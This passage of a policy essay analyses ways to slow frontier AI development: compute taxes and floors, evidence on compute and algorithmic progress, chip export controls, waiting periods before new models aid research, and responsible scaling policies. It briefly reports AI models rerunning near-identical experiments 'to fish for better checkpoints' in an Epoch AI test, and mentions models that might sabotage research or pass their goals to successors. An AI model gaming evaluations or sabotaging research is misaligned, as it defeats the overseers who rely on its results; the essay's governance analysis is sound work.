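A tax allows the most valuable work to continue, because companies drop the projects that are worth least to them. It also raises money that governments could spend on preparation. An arbitrary ceiling might stop a valuable medical project and leave a trivial one untouched, depending on which company had allowance to spare. (Calero also proposes a tax on the use of capable models, but that is meant to slow job losses.)

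A fixed tax gets weaker as AI improves. Suppose a company expects $3 of value from each extra $1 of research compute. With a 200% tax, the purchase would only break even. If better algorithms raise the expected value to $5, the tax has to be 400% to have the same effect. Calero sees some benefit in this, since it allows progress to continue and reduces the overhang. But a government that wants to keep AI development at a particular speed would have to keep raising the rate.

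The companies willing to pay the most for compute may also be the most dangerous. If AI is close to automating research, the company nearest to that point would gain the most from more compute and would pay almost any tax on it. This is a serious weakness of the tax, because supporters of pacing worry most about this scenario, and it is a good reason for Calero to keep the hard ceiling.

He is less keen on tradable permits, the system many governments use for carbon emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a FLOP of frontier research is more dangerous than a FLOP at an ordinary startup. Trading could move compute from harmless projects to risky ones without changing the total.

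### Reserving computing for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's compute floors would limit other research by reserving at least 70% of a frontier company's compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. The company could own any number of chips, and regulators would only need to check what share of its compute went to each use.

Because the limit is a share of a company's total compute, it lowers research compute once and then lets it grow again. If a company uses half its compute to improve its models, the rule cuts that share tenfold, to 5%. If the company's total compute then grows 2.5x a year, its research compute returns to the original amount after about two and a half years. Serving more customers would also entitle a company to do more research, which favors companies that are already big. To hold development at a steady speed, officials would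 have to keep raising the minimums.

The customer floor has some obvious loopholes. A company that knew the rule was coming could stockpile training data. Once the rule was in force, the company could "sell" computing power to an outside firm, which would use it to generate data or run reinforcement learning, and then buy back the results. It could also train on records of what its models did for customers. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and would have auditors confirm that the customers were real. These measures would not stop people from finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

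A different problem with the safety floor is that safety research often makes models more capable too. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of this research and nearly all of the code. A company that secretly used the compute reserved for safety on capabilities research would then be paying for work it had to give to its competitors. Auditors would let companies keep some secrets, such as details of a model's design, but would make sure they published any advances in capability.

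This removes much of the incentive to cheat but could make the safety research worse. The most useful experiments may need a company's real production code, which it won't want to reveal. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% only once the rules seemed to work.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model simulates such floors, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumes that safety work produces enough useful knowledge to count as another 5% of compute for capabilities research, so the real limit is closer to 10%. Progress slows, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels, before the period when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable. In the same simulation, a rule against using AI models less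 than nine months old for research has the opposite pattern, with faster progress early on and slower progress later.

These are projections from the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters, so they can't establish how much progress depends on compute. Other researchers have tried to measure that directly.

### Whether better algorithms need more computing

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in the main stage of training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how much computing power the experiments behind each improvement took, based on the paper that introduced it. It then examines how many of those experiments would have been possible under various limits on computing power.

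"Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models" estimates the computing power used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if total operations had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or if hardware had been capped at eight H100 chips. The paper concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

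A limit on operations and a limit on the number of chips stop different work. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations to develop, since they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, but some of these nine needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so a limit of eight chips would have prevented its development even though a limit on operations would have allowed it. A researcher with few chips can compensate by running them for longer, but this doesn't get around a limit on operations.

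Barnett counted only experiments that researchers reported, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea works at scale. His list also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and everything in later training, including reinforcement learning. However, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it.

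Developing new ideas also takes increasing amounts of computing power. Among improvements that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5x a year. Barnett projected that the typical improvement would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and he thinks a limit at that level could slow progress by then. A ceiling on research computing that doubled each year would grow more slowly than the computing power needed, so it would gradually become stricter in practice.

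Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual improvements from a small modern model, they found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017.

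Their explanation is that the largest improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with more compute. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that Transformers were 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352 times at the scale of 2023. These estimates count only the original way of scaling Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, added a factor of 3.7.

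In total they can account for a 3,360-fold improvement, 88% of which (on a logarithmic scale) comes from these two changes. At very small scales, the total might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Barnett measured how much computing power it takes to invent an improvement, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the improvement helps afterwards. Barnett estimates that the Transformer's inventors needed about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight chips, which almost any proposed limit would have allowed. But most of the Transformer's benefit came later, when companies used it in far larger runs. Under a strict ceiling, researchers could have invented it without finding out how well it worked at that scale.

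This makes a big difference to the example of a ceiling that doubles each year. Suppose that 88% of today's software progress depends on training runs getting larger, and that this share slows in proportion when their growth slows. Software progress would then fall from 10x a year to about 3.2x. Effective compute would grow 6.3-fold instead of 20-fold. AI would progress at 47% of its normal speed, so a normal year's progress would take about 25 months.

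| Assumption about software progress | Speed, runs double yearly | Speed, runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the ceiling | 77% | 59% |
| 88% depends on growing runs | 47% | 7% |

Under a fixed ceiling, one assumption gives a moderate slowdown and the other a near halt. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. The 88% figure describes progress up to 2023, and the experiments behind it used tiny models. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends results from small training runs across about five orders of magnitude.

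Ho also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress. In the year before he wrote, models became more capable without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if software progress mostly requires larger runs. A ceiling on training runs would not limit this kind of progress, but a ceiling on R&D compute would limit more of it, since companies use a lot of computing to generate and test data. This is probably the best argument for the broader limit, though it would be hard to enforce.

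The same disagreement affects estimates of how fast AI could improve itself. If algorithms can improve without larger training runs, a company with automated researchers could advance very quickly even under a ceiling on run size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then greatly improve algorithms, but the benefits would have to wait for larger runs, so a ceiling on run size would strongly limit recursive self-improvement.

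### Chip export controls as a test

The closest thing to a real experiment in limiting computing power is in China. Since 2022, US-led export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying many of the most advanced chips and the machines to make them. If having less computing power greatly slows AI progress, Chinese models should be falling further behind.

Chinese AI models don't seem to be catching up with American ones. Epoch AI found that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July, Chris McGuire estimated the gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

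The estimates for hacking ability are similar. A joint US and UK assessment placed Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model in July, about six months behind, although CAISI based its overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind.

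Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, and the number of months per point varies. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months.

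The trend matters more than the exact gap. If the controls had held China to 77% of the American speed, the gap would have widened by nearly three months a year, or more than eight months over three years. But the 2026 estimates are close to the average since 2023. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November, though, that the gap might grow to up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese companies.

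Barnett expected a steady gap like this one because he thought rival countries already had enough hardware to develop new algorithms. But the controls are a poor test of his theory. The White House says that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3, trained it with banned American chips in Thailand and with data it took from American models without permission. If so, Moonshot had more computing power than the controls were supposed to allow, and it needed less than it would have without American models to copy. It is also impossible to observe how well China would have done with unrestricted chips, and it might have caught up completely.

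Even perfectly enforced export controls would be weak evidence of how a limit on the leading developers would affect progress, because developers that are behind can copy the leaders. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues think it might take only about six months. On either estimate, American companies have limited time to go slower on their own. But if a ceiling applied to every leading developer, nobody would have a stronger model to copy, and progress could slow much more than it has under the export controls.

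## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

A new model helps its developer's researchers write code, run experiments and find bugs faster, so they finish the next model sooner, and that one speeds them up again. A waiting period interrupts this loop by making researchers work with older models for a while. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

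How much a wait slows progress depends mostly on how much more a new model helps with research than the one before it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

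The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers.

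Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress with labor alone would take about 3.5 times as much labor, but if compute also doubled, twice the labor would be enough. If he is right, a waiting period affects a smaller part of the acceleration than METR's estimate implies, and limits on R&D compute would have more effect.

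Other companies describe a similar loop. One in ten researchers at OpenAI now uses more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. We can't tell from either fact how much sooner a model arrived because of AI.

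AI is still much worse at replacing researchers than at helping them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access.

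By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Epoch AI credited it with 15% after adjusting for its method making training much slower. This small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still failed to match SDPO, though they had probably seen the SDPO paper during training.

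This was a single task, so the result is weak evidence about how far away full automation is. It is also consistent with METR's finding, since a model that can't run a research project may still save researchers a lot of time on coding. The situation could change quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

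### Fourteen days, 90 days or nine months

Anthropic's 14-day commitment is the shortest. As Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes it, the promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and rules out only research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can use the model immediately, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. (It is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.)

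Amodei proposes a law requiring the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and forbid only using them to improve the capabilities of later frontier models, so safety research could continue. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will too.

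The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is the strictest. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. The rule would also stop a company from using a rival's newest model for research, whereas Anthropic's promise covers only the models it trains itself.

A nine-month wait has benefits besides slowing progress. It delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Customers would also probably get the model before its developer could use it for research, which would give the public time to see what it can do. With a 14-day wait, a company could easily put a model to work on its successor before anyone outside the company had tried it.

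### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose a company takes T days to get from one model to the next, and has to wait w days before using each new model. If all research stopped during the wait, each cycle would take T + w days, so progress would run at T/(T + w) of its normal speed. This is the most a wait could slow the company down. With a 120-day cycle, a 14-day wait would reduce speed to about 90% of normal at worst.

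The actual effect is smaller because people keep working with the previous model, training runs continue, and the company can use some of the wait for safety tests it would have done anyway. If researchers get a fraction r as much done with the previous model as with the new one, a wait of w days that is shorter than the cycle adds only (1 − r) × w days.

A plausible value for r is 80%. If a year of new models doubles the speed of research, as METR's estimate roughly suggests, and the company finishes three models a year, each one makes research about 26% faster than the last. The previous model is then about 79% as useful as the new one. A 60-day wait would add 12 days to the cycle instead of 60.

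| Wait | Speed if all research stops | Speed if each older model is 80% as useful as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 98% |
| 60 days | 67% | 91% |
| 90 days | 57% | 87% |
| 270 days | 31% | 71% |

The nine-month wait needs a different calculation because it is longer than the cycle. Researchers would spend the first 100 days of each cycle working at 64% of normal speed with a model two generations behind the newest, and the next 70 days at 80% with a model one generation behind. In those 170 days, they would do 120 days' worth of normal research.

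The r = 80% column is calculated as if faster research came entirely from better models. If Tadepalli is right that much of the speedup comes from computing power, older models are closer substitutes for new ones and all of these waits have less effect.

More detailed simulations also show modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

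Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model goes through one. Both delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Because the two analyses share a forecasting model, their agreement is not evidence that the model is right.

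Häggström makes a more generous estimate for the 14-day wait. He assumes that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach the point of no return and that nothing happens during the waits, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He still considers this hopelessly inadequate, since Anthropic could stop building such systems altogether. Lifland is more favorable. He calls the wait's effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practicing the technique before anyone needs a longer version.

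A waiting period of fixed length slows AI development more as research speeds up. If the time between models fell from 120 days to 30, a 14-day wait would take up a much larger part of each cycle. It could cut the speed of development to 68% of its normal rate at worst, or to 91% if the previous model were 80% as useful as the new one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, the wait would slow development more as progress became more dangerous.

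Waiting periods might also be easier to agree on. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development should expect a wait to have little effect, so they have less reason to oppose one.

The disadvantage of a waiting period is its slow start. When a rule takes effect, researchers lose only the newest models, whereas a cap on research computing takes away much of their capacity at once. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Political difficulties aside, the post favors using both, with the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term benefits.

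### Deciding what counts as AI research

Every version of the rule so far requires someone to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between those jobs and a model building its successor without human help, which leaves most of what AI companies now do with their models in dispute.

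Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't give a precise definition. They propose that companies log every computing job, use AI and people to classify the jobs, and let an outside auditor check the results. Each company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research.

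This should catch a company that runs thousands of prohibited experiments. It would be harder to catch a researcher who asks the new model which experiment to try next. The question uses almost no computing power, but a good answer could save weeks. Auditors would have to search transcripts of employees' conversations with the model, which Dean and Larsen would include in most of the logs.

The safety exemption makes this harder, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Without the exemption, though, safety researchers would have to use older, less capable models to study and monitor new ones.

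*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. Employees could use a new model only for safety testing until the wait ended, so nobody would have to decide whether some other task counted as AI research. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. In an emergency, an auditor could approve early use of a specific model for a specific incident. The drawback is that the company would also lose the model's help with harmless work, such as accounting, during the wait.

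### Small steps and unfinished models

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. This might work under Amodei's proposed law, which covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Suppose that means an improvement of five points on some index. A company that improved its model by two points at a time could gain 20 points without ever waiting, as long as regulators compared each version only with the one before it. If the rule covered every step, small steps wouldn't help much, because researchers would always be at least 14 days behind the newest version.

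The proposal by annawang fixes this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The third two-point step would then put the company six points ahead of that model and trigger the rule. Regulators would still need a measure of capability that companies couldn't game.

A company could also delay the official end of training. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when training ends, but a model can be very capable long before then. If researchers could use unfinished versions, known as checkpoints, they could get most of the new model's help before the wait began. A company could instead declare a model finished early, wait the required time and then train it further. Anthropic may not intend to do either, but a law would have to cover companies that would.

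Under annawang's rule, a company would send an auditor a hash for each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact internal numbers. The wait would start on the date the company sent the hash, regardless of when it said training had ended. If the company then changed the model at all, the hash would no longer match.

Taken strictly, this rule would restart the clock after even a minor bug fix. The clock could instead start from an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final model, but someone would have to judge the similarity. Developers could keep training during the wait. A stricter rule could prohibit that, but annawang rejects it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and an overhang would build up.

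All these checks depend on auditors knowing about all of a company's computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run a prohibited model on chips that nobody monitors. A waiting period doesn't limit computing power, but enforcing one against a company determined to cheat would take much of the same monitoring as enforcing such a limit.

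## Commitments that make scaling depend on safeguards

Under a conditional scaling commitment, any delay lasts until safeguards are ready, whereas a waiting period ends after a set number of days even if no one has made the model safer. A company tests its models for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it trains or releases anything more capable.

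These commitments slow development only when safety work takes longer than capabilities work. Suppose models take six months to get from one capability threshold to the next, and the safeguards for the next threshold take four months to build. A company that starts both at once never has to wait. If the safeguards take 12 months, the company waits six months at each threshold and progresses at half speed.

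The company can get back to full speed by putting more people on safeguards, which is the main attraction of the design. It can also do so by deciding that weaker safeguards are good enough, or that its model hasn't quite crossed the threshold.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research group. California, New York and the EU have begun to require leading developers to publish such frameworks.

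The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to models that could help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards such models would need. It called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

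Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were supposed to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. With this safety margin, a model that narrowly passed one test could increase fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

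How long this margin lasts depends on how fast AI is improving. At the 50-fold yearly growth in effective compute estimated earlier, a sixfold margin lasts five and a half months. With tests three months apart, Anthropic might find out three months late, leaving two and a half months to build the safeguards. If building them took a year, Anthropic would have to hold back more capable models for the remaining nine and a half months. With ninefold yearly growth, the margin would last almost ten months.

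Anthropic had trouble following these rules in the policy's first year, according to an October 2024 review in its record of the policy's revisions (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

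The three days hardly matter, but the missing margin does, because without it a company may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

### What replaced the promise to pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals.

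Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a much higher threshold. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a commitment that partly overlaps with AI R&D-4.

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. Much stronger security, enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

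Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. It commits the company to delay development mainly when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic also intends to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

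The first condition will rarely hold if Amodei is right that the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The second requires coordination, and Anthropic dropped its promise because that coordination was lacking. In the usual situation, a close race in which some companies are less careful, neither condition holds and the policy leaves any delay to Anthropic's discretion. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

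If Anthropic decides to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Companies usually don't volunteer this much, but the requirement is to justify going fast, so a company with good reasons can still go as fast as it likes.

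### The case for and against the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. The first is that thresholds proved vague in practice. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

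Any threshold has this problem, whoever enforces it. If development continues while the tests run, the results always apply to an old model. To avoid that, developers would have to wait for the slowest test, which could slow progress far more than building the safeguards would.

Anthropic's second reason is that governments, especially the US federal government, were doing little about AI safety. The third is that one company can't meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. A company that had promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause for years. Anthropic argues that less careful developers would then set the pace, though it concedes that this had not yet happened.

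The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to convince itself that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could lead to enormous costs or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says the biggest change in that version is the move away from an implied promise to pause.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. The first version had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. But Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund criticize the company for not correcting them.

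Anthropic has also changed its default from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors had weaker ones, to weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company that wanted to move faster under the old arrangement had to make the embarrassing announcement that it was relaxing a promise, whereas now it only has to find that the conditions for a stronger promise don't apply.

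Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. Even so, they ended up more positive than they began, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. They particularly like the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses internally and explain why it decided to proceed.

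They are probably right that the old promise would have failed in a close race. But a promise can be useful even if a company would eventually break it, because the breach shows everyone that something has gone wrong and is much harder to ignore than a long risk report.

Anthropic replaced binding requirements with a list of public safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success. In February, the company set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. It was moderately confident of finishing by January 1, 2027, and finished on October 6. So public goals can speed up safety work without a threat to stop development. However, Anthropic chose both the goal and the test of success, and would have continued to build more capable models if it had failed.

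### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, so that rating can slow research as well as release.

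Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before releasing the model to the public. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also does this review before large-scale internal use. In principle, it could have a finished model that its own researchers weren't yet allowed to use widely.

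All three companies have kept the option to relax their commitments if their rivals are less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce any change and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its use of the framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar rules. If every company has such a clause, the least careful company can give all the others grounds to loosen their limits.

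The companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. OpenAI has one for hacking, but Anthropic's policy does not. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without making them a formal category, and version 3.0 of its policy removed the earlier references to them. Two months later, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos caused alarm over hacking.

### Whether crossing a threshold has slowed anyone down

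Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it hadn't established that it was. The protections included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, as well as tighter security against theft.

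Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that a threshold can produce safeguards. The company credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. There is much less evidence that the threshold slowed development. The safeguards were ready when the model was, and Anthropic says the burden on its operations was reasonable. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model would have come out earlier without them.

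The November 2026 crossing is a harder test because it directly concerns the speed of AI development. Under version 3.4, the threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling.

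Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. At the doubled rate, the old sixfold margin would last about five months instead of almost ten.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. In a filing for its share sale, the company had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in a revised filing that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner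 points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to that threshold, with a range of uncertainty that extended to both sides. METR couldn't be sure even though it had extensive access to private data and was looking back over several months. A regulator would have to make the same judgment sooner and probably with less information.

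Crossing the threshold added few new requirements. Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, thorough records of AI development, alignment tests, strong internal attempts to break its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. The company had launched the security projects by April, and in October it met its goal for trying to break its safeguards. A separate clause makes outside review mandatory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model over the threshold. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, so the company-wide announcement doesn't obviously trigger that clause, though METR has reviewed part of one report anyway.

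Anthropic did slow down 20 days after the filing. It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei says the decision was proactive and that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted it. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, and Constantin reports that this pushed back some launches.

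Both decisions work like conditional commitments, since more capable models have to wait for better safeguards. But the written policy didn't require either, and Amodei calls such steps experiments. The crossing may have influenced him, or he may have been following his September argument for slower progress.

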